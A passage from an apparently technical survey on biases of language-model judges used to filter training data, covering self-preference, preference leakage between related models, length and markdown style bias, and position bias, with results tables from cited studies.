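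Subtracting the baseline probably does not fully remove a judge's general preferences in style and length, although Yang and colleagues argue that it does. In the baseline, both answers come from other models and either can be the target. A judge that favors bullet points will find them in the target about as often as in the alternative, so this preference does not raise the baseline. But if the judge also writes in bullet points, the preference does raise the share of wins for its own answers. Part of LongCat's 30.7 points could therefore come from a preference for a style that it also uses, and Claude may prefer a style that it seldom uses.

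The definition of equal quality also depends on two language models. Three human experts sorted 1,000 answers, chosen because they were hard to tell apart, into groups of similar quality. Their groups matched the automatic method's on 79.8 percent of pairs, so some pairs labeled equal probably weren't.

To reduce self-preference, Yang and colleagues had judges pick the better answer separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and the answer that won a majority of these was the winner. Among four models that had strongly favoured themselves, self-preference fell by an average of 31.5 percent. LongCat's fell by 69.9 percent, so the other three must have improved much less on average. The method needs more computation and only works when there are two answers to compare.

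### The effect of an author label

Some prompts tell the judge who wrote the text, for example by asking a model to check its own previous answer. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this information alone changes the score.

One study avoided differences in writing style by having ten models choose story elements instead of writing text. Each model made 30 selections of 20 elements from a fixed list of 200. All ten models then scored the 300 selections from 1 to 7 for originality, coherence and two other qualities. Each model still had characteristic choices, and a simple classifier could identify which model had made a selection 50.7 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent by chance.

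Without labels, seven of the ten judges gave their own selections a higher average score than those of other models. Kimi K2.6 gave its own selections an average of 4.88 and those of other models 3.79, but most other judges also rated Kimi's selections highly. Chae and colleagues adjusted for the quality of each model's selections and the strictness of each judge, and excluded two judges that gave almost every selection one of two adjacent scores. The average self-preference was then 0.003 points (95 percent confidence interval −0.05 to 0.06). With all ten judges included, it was 0.18 points.

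In the second experiment, the researchers paired selections by the judge with selections by other models that had received almost the same score from the judge. They then labeled each selection for the judge as its own or another language model's, and half of these labels were false.

| Actual author | Average score when labelled as the judge's own | Average score when labelled as another model's |
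|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The scores depended on the label and hardly on the actual author. All ten judges gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own. Compared with their scores without labels, six both raised scores for selections labelled as their own and lowered scores for those labelled as another model's.

The effect was smaller when the same models judged 90 research proposals on a scale from 1 to 10. Labeling a proposal as the judge's own raised the overall score by 0.20 and the novelty score by 0.24, but lowered the feasibility score by 0.12. Because the label's effect depends on the criterion, subtracting a fixed amount from every score would not correct it.

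A filter can avoid label effects by not naming the author in the prompt. The result without labels shows only that these judges did not favour their own choice of content, because selections from a fixed list can't contain the phrasing that makes a model's text familiar or recognisable.

### Judges from the same family

A developer who doesn't want a model to grade its own text may use a larger or newer model from the same family. Awuni and colleagues tested how judges treat related models, using four families from 2024: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. A judge from each family compared answers from every pair of families to 194 prompts, in both orders, for 9,312 judgments. No judge saw its own answers.

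The table compares how different judges rated the same answers. It gives the share of comparisons that each family's answers won, counting half a win for each side when the judge's verdict changed with the order of the answers. A simpler measure, how much more often a judge votes for its own family than for others, mostly reflected the quality of the answers. It made Qwen look strongly biased and Yi look fair, largely because judges from every family tended to like Qwen's answers and dislike Yi's.

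| Author of the answers | Share won with a judge from the same family | Average share won with the other three judges | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.459 | 0.084 |
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.544 | 0.076 |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.421 | 0.076 |
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.509 | 0.034 |

The average difference was 6.7 percentage points. Yi's judge gave Yi's answers slightly less than half of the wins, but the other judges gave them far fewer. Adjusting for human verdicts on a subset of the pairs did not reduce the effect, although the two human raters agreed on only about two-thirds of the pairs they saw.

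The judges' probabilities provide some evidence for familiarity. The average log-probability per token was −0.69 for answers from the judge's own family and −1.38 for answers from other families. These correspond to perplexities of about 2.0 and 4.0, where perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. The judge was roughly as uncertain about each token as if it had two equally likely choices for its own family's answers and four for other families' answers.

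When Awuni and colleagues added this difference to a statistical model of the verdicts, the coefficient for belonging to the same family fell by 61 percent, from 0.299 to 0.116, but remained statistically significant. The drop does not prove that familiarity caused most of the preference, because whatever makes an answer predictable to a judge might also make it better by that judge's standards.

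Similar preferences appear in image captioning. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (Koyama, Wada and colleagues, 2026), twelve models that can read images wrote 54,000 captions and scored all of them. With scores adjusted for each judge's strictness and each writer's quality, every model rated its own captions above the average they received. Some related models also favoured one another, perhaps because they shared components and training data.

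Whether the judge and the writer come from the same model family seems to matter less in judging stories. *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?* (Garg, 2026) compared judges trained to have different characters. A judge's character changed its scores for identical stories, but judges only slightly favoured stories by models with their own character or from their own family. Judges were also no better at recognising a model's character when it came from their own family. In a filter, the judge's character would therefore matter more for setting the threshold than for choosing between stories by different models.

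### Preference leakage

A judge can also favour text from a model trained on the output of the judge or a closely related model. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) defines preference leakage as inflated scores for a student model whose training data came from a model related to the judge. The name is modelled on data leakage, in which test questions end up in the training data.

They distinguish three kinds of relationship between generator and judge:

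- They are the same model.
- One inherits from the other, because developers fine-tuned it from that model or trained it on that model's output.
- They belong to the same family, such as two versions of GPT.

To test the first kind, Li and colleagues had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public collection of instructions. They fine-tuned two student models, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B, separately on each set of answers, making three versions of each student. Both students started as pre-trained models without instruction tuning, since earlier tuning might have included other models' output. The three generators then judged the students' answers against each other on Arena-Hard (500 difficult questions) and AlpacaEval 2.0 (805 questions).

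The preference leakage score compares two judges' verdicts on the same pair of students. Let *W*(*i*, *j*) be the win rate that judge *j* gives to the student trained on model *i*'s answers. The excess for student *i* is:

excess(*i*) = [*W*(*i*, *i*) − *M*(*i*, *j*)] / *M*(*i*, *j*), where *M*(*i*, *j*) = [*W*(*i*, *i*) + *W*(*i*, *j*)] / 2

The preference leakage score is the average of the excesses for the two students. Here is an invented example without ties.

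| | Win rate of student 1 | Win rate of student 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 70% | 30% |
| Judge 2 | 50% | 50% |

Student 1 has a mean win rate of 60 percent, and its own judge gives it 10 points more, so its excess is 10/60, or 16.7 percent. Student 2 has a mean win rate of 40 percent and an excess of 10/40, or 25 percent. The score is the average of the two excesses, 20.8 percent.

Both judges see the same answers, so a real difference in quality between the students does not by itself produce a high score. But you can't tell from the score which judge is biased. If the two students in the example are equally good, judge 2 is fair and judge 1's bias causes the whole effect.

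| Generators that also judged | Student | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | Mistral 7B | 28.7% | 18.4% | 23.6% |
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | Qwen 2.5 14B | 37.1% | 18.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | Mistral 7B | 13.1% | 19.8% | 16.4% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | Qwen 2.5 14B | 25.4% | 18.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | Mistral 7B | −1.5% | 1.4% | −0.1% |
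| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | Qwen 2.5 14B | 1.0% | 2.3% | 1.7% |

For two evenly matched students, a score of 28.7 percent would mean that each judge gave its own student about 64 percent of the wins. A bias that large could reverse many comparisons between models.

All four high scores involve Gemini, while GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 show almost no leakage as a pair. These two may have judged each other's students fairly, or they may prefer the same style to the same degree, which would give the same win rates and therefore a score of zero. Either way, the whole table is weaker evidence of a universal bias than the four high scores would be on their own.

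### How closely related the models have to be

Li and colleagues tested the other relationships with Mistral students and the GPT-4o and Gemini pair. To test inheritance, they trained one student on the judge's answers, had it write new training data, and trained a second student on that data.

| Relationship between generator and judge | Average leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Generator trained on the judge's answers, same prompts | 19.3% |
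| Generator trained on the judge's answers, different prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family, similar generation | 8.9% |
| Same family, older generation | 2.8% |

The preference barely weakened over two rounds of training. Inheritance, where one model learns from another's output, mattered more than belonging to the same family. This is awkward for developers, because they can tell a model's family from its name but often can't tell whose output it learned from.

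The 23.6 percent leakage score came from ordinary fine-tuning on the generator's answers. In another test, the student first learned from human-written examples and then produced pairs of answers, and the generator only chose the better one in each pair. Training on these choices gave a leakage score of 5.2 percent. This is closer to filtering, so a judge that only selects examples may pass on less of its preferences than a model that writes them. But the experiment changed both the training method and the model's role, so it can't show how much each contributed.

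In the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 families, the smallest students tested, with 1 to 3 billion parameters, had higher leakage scores than the larger ones. Li and colleagues suggest that small models mainly pick up features that recur throughout the data, such as format.

The researchers also replaced part of the generated data with human-written examples or with answers from a mixture of other models, while keeping the total at 30,000 examples. Leakage rose as the share of data from the related generator increased from 10 to 70 percent, with no clear level below which it disappeared. Mixing in other data therefore reduces leakage but does not eliminate it.

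The judges' preference for their own students did not seem to depend on recognising them. When asked whether a text came from their own student, the judges were right 30 to 53 percent of the time, no better than guessing. A small BERT classifier told the three students' answers apart with 82.4 percent accuracy, so the text contained consistent differences.

Li and colleagues tested which features of the answers contributed to leakage by having Qwen 3 8B rewrite them, removing the original style, format or wording one at a time while keeping the meaning. They also replaced Gemini 1.5 with Gemini 2.0 as judge. For the GPT-4o and Gemini pair, leakage fell from 17.5 percent to 9.0 percent without the original style, 9.8 percent without the format and 11.2 percent without the wording. For Llama and Gemini, it fell from 18.8 percent to about 14.5 percent when either style or format changed, but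 changing the wording made almost no difference. Leakage was also lowest for mathematics questions, where judgments depend less on taste.

The remedies worked less well on real human comparisons. Li and colleagues collected pairs in which people had chosen the better answer and one answer came from a model trained on GPT output, such as Vicuna or Alpaca. They measured how often GPT-4 picked that model's answer when people preferred the other one, and subtracted how often it made the opposite mistake.

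| Remedy | Difference in error rates, in points |
|---|---|
| None | 17.8 |
| Prompting the judge to avoid the bias | 18.3 |
| Reasoning before the verdict | 15.6 |
| Paraphrasing the answers | 18.7 |
| Automatic calibration | 20.7 |
| Contextual calibration | 7.3 |

Contextual calibration estimates the judge's bias from a separate set of examples and adjusts later scores to correct for it. It worked best by far, but a developer first needs suitable examples. Paraphrasing did not help here, although rewriting had reduced leakage in the earlier test. The two tests used different judges, students and measures, so it isn't clear why the results differed.

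### When one family writes and filters

In most of these experiments, a judge chooses between texts by different authors. But a filter often scores candidates one at a time, and they may all come from one generator. If a related judge adds 0.4 to every score, the ranking stays the same, but a candidate that should score 3.7 now passes a threshold of 4. The developer can correct for this uniform increase by raising the threshold to 4.4.

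If familiarity is part of the cause, the increase probably varies between candidates. One in the judge's usual style might gain 0.6, while an unusual one gains only 0.1. A single threshold can't correct for both, and the filter will tend to drop the unusual candidates, which would have added variety. If several generators supply the candidates, the filter will also keep too many from models related to the judge. Synth-PPD, in which GPT-4.1 checked labels from GPT-4o-mini, had only one generator, so the main risk was that the two models would make the same labelling mistakes.

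Using a judge from another family should reduce the extra credit for familiar text, but models from different companies can still have similar preferences. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) reports that judges favour other models that behave similarly to them. Undisclosed training on another company's output can create this similarity. The near-zero leakage between GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 may be an example of two families with similar preferences.

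Unrelated judges can also make the same mistakes, as nine judges from seven families did in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. A shared mistake can let a wrong answer through even when no judge favours particular models. In the image-captioning experiments, Koyama and colleagues reduced preferences for particular models by combining several judges' scores. Averaging works when the judges' preferences differ, but correcting an error they all make requires evidence from outside the models, such as a source text or a verified answer.

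An unrelated judge may also be less accurate. In a hypothetical pool of 10,000 candidates, 7,000 are good. A strong judge from the generator's family passes 95 percent of the good candidates and 36 percent of the bad ones, so it keeps 6,650 good and 1,080 bad, for a precision of 86.0 percent. A weaker judge from another family passes 80 percent of the good candidates and 40 percent of the bad ones, so it keeps 5,600 good and 1,200 bad, for a precision of 82.4 percent. The related judge is the better choice in this example despite its bias.

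## Length bias and style bias

Switching to a judge from another model family may reduce self-preference, but the new judge can still favour long answers or answers full of bullet points. A judge has length bias if length changes its scores when quality is equal, and style bias if formatting or tone changes them when content is equal. A correlation between length and score does not prove length bias, because longer answers often contain more information.

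Suppose a generator writes 100 long answers and 100 short ones, and 80 of the long answers but only 40 of the short ones cover everything the question asked for. A judge that ignores length gives every complete answer a 5 and every incomplete one a 3. The long answers then average 4.6 and the short ones 3.8, although the judge has no length bias. Conversely, a judge biased toward length might give both groups the same average if the long answers are mostly worse.

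A better method is to vary the length of a single answer and track what else changes. The table shows this for the question "Why is Venus hotter than Mercury?" and the answer "Its thick atmosphere traps heat."

| Change | New answer | Verdict of a judge without length bias |
|---|---|---|
| Padding by repetition | "Its thick atmosphere traps heat. In other words, heat can't easily escape because the atmosphere is so thick." | A tie, or a win for the shorter original |
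| Added correct detail | "Its thick atmosphere, which is mostly carbon dioxide, traps heat." | A win for the longer answer if the criteria reward detail, otherwise a tie |
| Truncation | "Its thick" | A win for the longer original |

Padding an answer without adding information is the only way to isolate the effect of length, because a judge that prefers an answer with added detail may be rewarding the detail. Truncating an answer is a useful control for detecting a judge that always picks the shorter answer, but it can't detect one that always picks the longer answer.

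### Repetition and added information

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues tested whether LLM judges prefer padded answers. They took 23 chatbot answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 reword the list without adding information, and put the reworded list in front of the original. A five-item list became a ten-item list that made every point twice. Claude v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded version for 21 of the 23 answers, while GPT-4 preferred it for only 2. All three judges correctly declared a tie when they saw two identical answers.

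Later work found that GPT-4 rewarded extra information much more than extra words. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 compare its ordinary answers with altered ones. An answer repeated three times won less than half the time against a single copy. Answers padded with broad, unrelated details also lost to the ordinary ones. Answers written to be comprehensive beat the ordinary ones, which beat answers written to be concise.

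Hu and colleagues conclude that length affects the win rate mainly through the amount of information in an answer. They estimate this amount using conditional entropy, which measures how unpredictable the answer is given the instruction. But an invented fact can be just as unpredictable as a true one, so this measure does not distinguish correct from false detail. The faulty answer about German inheritance law, which adds that the heir must obtain a court certificate, is longer and more detailed than the correct one. If a filter's judge rewards detail it cannot check, it may give the faulty answer the higher score.

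### Removing length from a win rate

Length can matter a great deal when a judge compares whole models. In AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions, a version of GPT-4 compares each model's answers with those of a baseline, GPT-4 Turbo. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) asked several models to answer as briefly as possible, normally, or in as much detail as possible. The baseline model's own win rate ranged from 22.9 to 64.3 percent, depending only on which of these three it was asked to do.

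To correct for length, they fitted a regression to the judge's votes on more than 120 models. In simplified notation, it predicts the probability that a model's answer beats the baseline's:

P(win) = logistic(θ + φ × tanh(*d* / *s*) + ψ × γ), where logistic(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*))

- θ is the model's general advantage over the baseline.
- *d* is the difference in length between the two answers, *s* is the standard deviation of such differences, and φ measures how strongly the votes depend on length.
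- γ is the difficulty of the instruction for the baseline, and ψ measures how much that difficulty affects the comparison.

The tanh function levels off, so a very large difference in length counts for only slightly more than a large one. After fitting the regression, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and recalculate the win rate. The result estimates how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

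For example, suppose an instruction's difficulty term is zero, θ is −0.4, φ is 0.8 and the model's answer is one standard deviation longer. The length term is 0.8 × 0.76, or about 0.61. The predicted chance of winning is logistic(0.21), or 55 percent. Without the length term, it is logistic(−0.4), or 40 percent.

| Model | Brief (raw) | Brief (corrected) | Normal (raw) | Normal (corrected) | Detailed (raw) | Detailed (corrected) |
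|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% | 41.9% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 64.3% | 51.6% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% | 18.2% | 15.7% | 25.3% | 24.4% | 30.3% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% | 23.0% | 18.3% | 23.7% | 24.6% | 23.2% |

The correction almost eliminated the effect for Mixtral but left a considerable one for Claude. It also reordered the leaderboard. Claude 3 Opus rose from 29.0 to 40.4 percent, while a version of Mistral whose answers were almost twice as long fell from 34.9 to 30.0. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. This increase was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07).

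If longer answers win because they contain more information, as Hu and colleagues' results suggest, setting the length term to zero also removes credit for that information. The regression uses only the judge's votes, with no separate measure of quality, so it can't separate useful detail from padding. Hu and colleagues instead compare each answer with a baseline answer of similar length. They tested Tulu 2 models this way before and after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. DPO still raised the win rate, but by less than on the original AlpacaEval, so greater length accounted for part of the apparent gain.

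Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that comparing answers as if they had equal length is a simplifying assumption, and that they tested the method only on AlpacaEval, whose instructions are fairly simple and in English. They also showed that the corrected win rate can be inflated by cutting most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters and leaving intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The raw win rate was then 3.7 percent, but the corrected one was 25.9 percent, because the regression attributed the losses to the answers' length instead of their missing content. Penalizing large values of φ reduced the corrected win rate to 12.2 percent.

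The correction doesn't work directly in a filter, because it adjusts a model's average win rate rather than each candidate's score. A developer could fit a similar regression to a judge's scores, but would need an independent measure of quality to avoid penalising candidates that are long for good reasons.

### Newer judges and markdown

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, measured length bias and style bias separately in five judges from 2024 and 2025. Gemini 2.5 Flash produced most of the test pairs:

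- 50 pairs of an answer and an expanded version that was meant to add no new facts. The answers averaged 64 words and the expansions 178.
- 50 pairs with the same content in plain prose and in markdown, a simple notation for headings, bullet points and bold type. Each judge saw these pairs in both orders.
- 25 pairs of a full answer, averaging 485 words, and a version cut at a sentence boundary to about 40 percent of its length.

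The bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge picked the longer or formatted answer, minus the share in which it picked the other answer. If a judge picked the longer answer in 30 of 50 pairs, picked the shorter one in 10 and declared 10 ties, its length bias would be 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40.

| Judge | Length bias | Style bias | Preferred the full answer to the truncated one |
|---|---|---|---|
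| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 | 88% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 | 96% |

Style bias was the largest bias in every judge except Llama, whose length bias was slightly larger. When both answers in a pair were identical, no judge favoured either position by more than 0.04.

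Soumik interprets Claude's score of −0.12 as a preference for concise answers, but that score corresponds to a difference of only six pairs out of 50, and the standard error of such a score can be as high as 0.14. The evidence that Claude lacked the preference for length found in Llama and Gemini Pro is much stronger than the evidence that it preferred shorter answers. A length correction developed for Llama could therefore make Claude's scores worse.

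Style bias also depended on the subject. Claude picked the markdown version every time for mathematics and factual questions but showed no net preference in creative writing. GPT-4o preferred plain prose for creative writing, with a score of −0.45. Headings and lists may make a technical answer easier to read, so some of the preference for markdown may be justified.

To check this, Soumik and a volunteer each compared 30 of the pairs without knowing in advance which side would have the markdown. They preferred the markdown version 57 percent of the time, while Gemini Pro picked it 97 percent of the time, Gemini Flash 90, Claude 83, Llama 73 and GPT-4o 53. The two people agreed with each other on only 53 percent of the pairs, about what chance would produce, so neither version was clearly better to these readers. Two raters, one of them the study's author, are too few to establish how much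 people in general like markdown, but the gap between their preference and Gemini's is much larger than the uncertainty of this sample.

### Which remedies helped

Soumik ran each judge with a plain prompt and with eight remedies. The main analysis covers four of the remedies: judging each pair in both orders and declaring a tie if the verdicts differ, using a rubric with five criteria, reasoning step by step before the verdict, and combining these three. The other four were repeated runs of one judge, a panel from several model families, a reference answer, and a fuller combination.

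The table shows how often each judge agreed with human labels on 400 pairs from MT-Bench.

| Judge | Plain prompt | Both orders | Rubric | Reasoning | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.7% | 66.0% | 66.2% | 65.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 68.2% | 65.5% | 65.5% | 71.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 58.8% | 60.0% | 65.2% | 69.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 68.0% | 67.2% | 66.0% | 69.5% |
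| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 66.5% | 64.0% | 65.4% | 65.7% |

Before correction for multiple tests, five of these gains were statistically significant: the combination for Claude, Flash and Llama, reasoning for Claude, and both orders for Flash. With 20 differences tested, some were likely to appear significant by chance. After correcting for this, three gains were significant in the main regression: the combination for Claude and Flash, and reasoning for Claude. Only the two from the combination were significant in a simpler paired test. Neither Gemini Pro nor GPT-4o improved significantly with any of the four remedies.

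A judge can agree with people more often without becoming less biased. People had labelled 24 percent of the pairs as ties, so a judge that never declared a tie could agree with them at most 76 percent of the time. Flash declared ties for only 4 percent of pairs with the plain prompt but 16 percent with the combination, which may explain part of its gain in agreement. Claude declared half as many ties with the combination, so its gain must have another explanation.

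The combination made most judges favour length more. Llama's length bias rose from 0.44 to 0.56, Flash's from 0.24 to 0.36, GPT-4o's from −0.04 to 0.28, and Claude's from −0.12 to 0.14. Only Gemini Pro's fell, from 0.40 to 0.32. A rubric that scores completeness and depth may lead a judge to favour the longer answer. Reasoning alone reduced style bias from 0.68 to 0.49 in Claude and from 0.76 to 0.60 in Gemini Pro, but no remedy reduced length bias in all the judges.

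The results also changed on LLMBar, a set of pairs in which one answer is clearly better but the other has superficial appeal. Reasoning raised Claude's accuracy from 74 to 87 percent, and GPT-4o's and Llama's by 3 to 4 points. The combination lowered Llama's accuracy from 66.5 to 53.5 percent, partly because it turned correct verdicts into ties whenever the verdicts differed between the two orders. Since a filter has to reject fluent but wrong candidates, LLMBar is probably a better guide than MT-Bench, and reasoning is the safer default.

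Soumik recommends putting answers into the same format before judging them. A filter could give the judge a plain-text copy of each candidate and keep the formatted original for training. This would not work for candidates whose layout carries meaning, such as tables or code.

These scores come from pairwise comparisons, which can make a small preference look large. If markdown added 0.1 to a judge's score, the judge could pick the formatted answer in every otherwise equal pair, giving a style bias of 1.0. In a pointwise filter with a threshold of 4, the same 0.1 would change the outcome only for candidates that would otherwise score between 3.9 and 4. A developer has to measure the change in pointwise scores to know how many candidates the bias admits.

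### Training on the longest answers

A judge's preference for length also complicates the evaluation of a filter. In *Long Is More for Alignment*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) filtered without a judge, keeping the 1,000 Alpaca examples with the longest responses. They trained Llama 2 7B on these and compared it with students trained on three other datasets: the full Alpaca set, the 1,000 Alpaca examples that ChatGPT had scored highest for AlpaGasus, and LIMA, a set of 1,000 examples that its developers had selected or written by hand.

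GPT-4 and PaLM 2, an older Google model, both preferred the answers of the student trained on the longest examples to those of the other three students. That student won 46.3 percent of comparisons against the LIMA student and lost 28.3 percent. It won 72.1 percent against a student trained on 1,000 random Alpaca examples and lost 9.9 percent.

ChatGPT gave most of the 1,000 longest examples a score of 3.5, so the AlpaGasus threshold of 4.5 would have removed them. In this case, the judge that selected the data evidently did not reward length for its own sake, but the judges that evaluated the student models preferred the one that wrote longer answers.

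The advantage was less consistent on benchmarks that score each student separately. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the judge compares the student with the much stronger GPT-4 Turbo, so all the win rates are low. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 grades answers from 1 to 10.

| Student | AlpacaEval, longest 1,000 | AlpacaEval, judge-selected 1,000 | MT-Bench, longest 1,000 | MT-Bench, judge-selected 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
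| Llama 2 7B | 3.16% | 2.69% | 3.96 | 3.63 |
| Llama 2 13B | 4.80% | 4.87% | 5.32 | 4.70 |
| Mistral 7B | 7.13% | 4.91% | 5.80 | 6.06 |

For Llama 2 7B, the difference on AlpacaEval is about four wins out of 805. When Zhao and colleagues repeated the experiment with Evol-Instruct, a set of 70,000 more complex examples, the judge-selected data scored slightly higher on AlpacaEval, 4.32 percent against 4.09. They suggest that Evol-Instruct has better data to begin with, which would make it easier to find good examples using ChatGPT's scores.

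The head-to-head results have two possible explanations. Long responses may give the student more to learn from. Zhao and colleagues found that the training error fell more slowly on them, which suggests they are harder to fit. Alternatively, the student may have learned to write long answers, which the judges then rewarded. On AlpacaEval, the student trained on the longest examples wrote answers more than twice as long as those of the student trained on examples the judge selected.

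Zhao and colleagues ran several checks on output length:

- They prevented the students trained on the full Alpaca set and on the judge-selected examples from ending an answer before 150 tokens. This made the answers about as long as those of the student trained on the longest examples, but the judges still preferred that student. This check is fairly weak, because forcing a model to continue after it has finished is likely to produce padding.
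- With Mistral 7B, they used prompts to match the lengths more naturally. The student trained on the longest examples averaged 158 tokens and the one trained on judge-selected examples 143, and the judges still preferred the former.
- The LIMA student wrote answers of similar length to those of the student trained on the longest examples, but lost more often than it won.
- For their best Llama 2 7B student, they raised the maximum length of an answer. Its average length rose from 1,801 to 2,478, while its win rate on AlpacaEval fell slightly, from 7.88 to 7.83 percent.

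Human raters also preferred the student trained on the longest examples to the one trained on all of Alpaca, in 71 percent of 425 votes. Zhao and colleagues told the raters to ignore length, but it is hard to know whether they did. The raters did not compare the student trained on the longest examples with the one trained on judge-selected data. On benchmarks with fixed answers, both of these students scored about one point higher than the original model, so any advantage of the longest examples was in how the student wrote its answers rather than in its knowledge.

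Zhao and colleagues consider these checks conclusive evidence that length bias doesn't explain the result. The Mistral comparison shows that length alone can't explain it, but doesn't rule out a preference for detail or style. Such a preference can have a large effect even without training. Hu and colleagues raised GPT-3.5's win rate on AlpacaEval from 15.5 to 29.9 percent just by prompting it for detailed, relevant and logical answers. A student model could gain in the same way by learning a more detailed style from its training examples.

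Style bias could also have contributed to Zhao and colleagues' strongest result. They had ChatGPT criticise and rewrite the 1,000 longest responses, and training on the new versions raised Llama 2 7B's win rate from 3.16 to 6.00 percent. Length can't explain the gain, because the model's answers became slightly shorter, but the rewriting prompt suggested adding bullet points. A developer comparing two filters could reduce this uncertainty by converting the students' answers to plain text, matching their lengths, and including tasks with known answers.

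### Length growth over repeated rounds

If a model trains on its own judgements more than once, a small preference for longer answers can accumulate. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 70B on its own judgements. In each round, the model wrote several answers to a prompt, scored them, and then trained with DPO on pairs of higher- and lower-scoring answers. Three rounds improved both its answers and its judging, and the final model did better on AlpacaEval 2.0 than several well-known systems, including Claude 2. Zhao and colleagues note that this training also encouraged more verbose answers.

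The growth can be rapid. If every round made answers 40 percent longer, they would be 2.7 times as long after three rounds. *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports that after three rounds without a length penalty, a 7-billion-parameter model wrote answers almost three times as long as GPT-4's, with meaningless repetition and needlessly complex reasoning. Its raw win rate had risen quickly, but its length-controlled win rate was far lower. A separate reward model gave the scores, so this can happen even when a model doesn't judge its own answers. With a length penalty, the model improved without its answers getting much longer.

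*Meta-Rewarding*, a later version of Yuan and colleagues' method, adds a third role, in which the model evaluates its own judgements and learns from those evaluations. The method also explicitly counters the judge's preference for verbose answers, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024).

More rounds of training do not always raise the win rate, even before correcting for length. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) trained a version of Llama 3 8B for three rounds on labels from an LLM judge. The raw win rate was 21.3 percent after the first round, 22.4 after the second and 19.8 after the third, while the length-controlled win rate was 20.3, 21.8 and 16.9. The larger fall in the length-controlled rate suggests that longer answers hid part of the decline. The paper proposes reusing the same prompts in every round as one possible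 cause of the decline.

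## Position bias

A judge that favours whichever answer comes first makes a comparison unfair, even if the two answers match in length and format. The swap test detects this position bias. The developer shows the judge answer A followed by answer B, then runs the same prompt with B first. A judge that picks A both times is responding to the text. If its choice changes from A to B, it is picking whichever answer comes first.

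A change of winner can also be noise, because a language model may give different verdicts on the same prompt. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) reports this for judges from two model families, even at temperature 0, the setting that makes a model's output most repeatable. Repeated runs in the same order measure this noise. In this invented example, a judge compares 100 pairs of answers ten times in each order and never declares a tie.

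| Behaviour over the 20 runs | Pairs | Expected changes of winner in a single swap test |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the same text every time | 74 | 0 |
| Picks the first answer every time | 14 | 14 |
| Picks the second answer every time | 4 | 4 |
| Picks at random | 8 | 4 |
| Total | 100 | 22 |

A single swap test would change the winner in about 22 pairs, but position bias accounts for only 18 of them. The rest are due to noise, which would change the winner in about 4 pairs even if the original order were run a second time.

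Another common measure is how often the first answer wins, which is 55 percent of the time in this example. This measure can hide position bias because preferences for the two positions cancel out. If the judge always picked the first answer in nine pairs and the second in another nine, the first answer would win exactly half the time, even though position would decide 18 verdicts.

Noise and position bias are hard to separate if the order within a pair varies between runs. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models judge 29 pairs 50 times each, and on average 13.6 percent of the verdicts differed from the majority. Yagubyan randomized the order each time, so this figure may include both effects.

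### From 2023 to current judges

Wang, Li and colleagues showed in *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (2023) that changing the order of the answers shown to an LLM judge could reverse its ranking of two models. They compared Vicuna-13B, an early open chatbot, with ChatGPT and with the weaker Alpaca-13B on 80 questions.

| Judge | Vicuna's opponent | Vicuna's win rate when first | Vicuna's win rate when second | Verdicts that changed |
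|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | ChatGPT | 2.5% | 82.5% | 66 of 80 |
| ChatGPT | Alpaca | 37.5% | 90.0% | 42 of 80 |
| GPT-4 | ChatGPT | 51.3% | 23.8% | 37 of 80 |
| GPT-4 | Alpaca | 92.5% | 92.5% | 4 of 80 |

ChatGPT favoured the second answer and GPT-4 the first, although both were prompted to ignore the order. Order affected GPT-4's verdicts much less when it compared Vicuna with Alpaca, probably because the difference in quality was larger.

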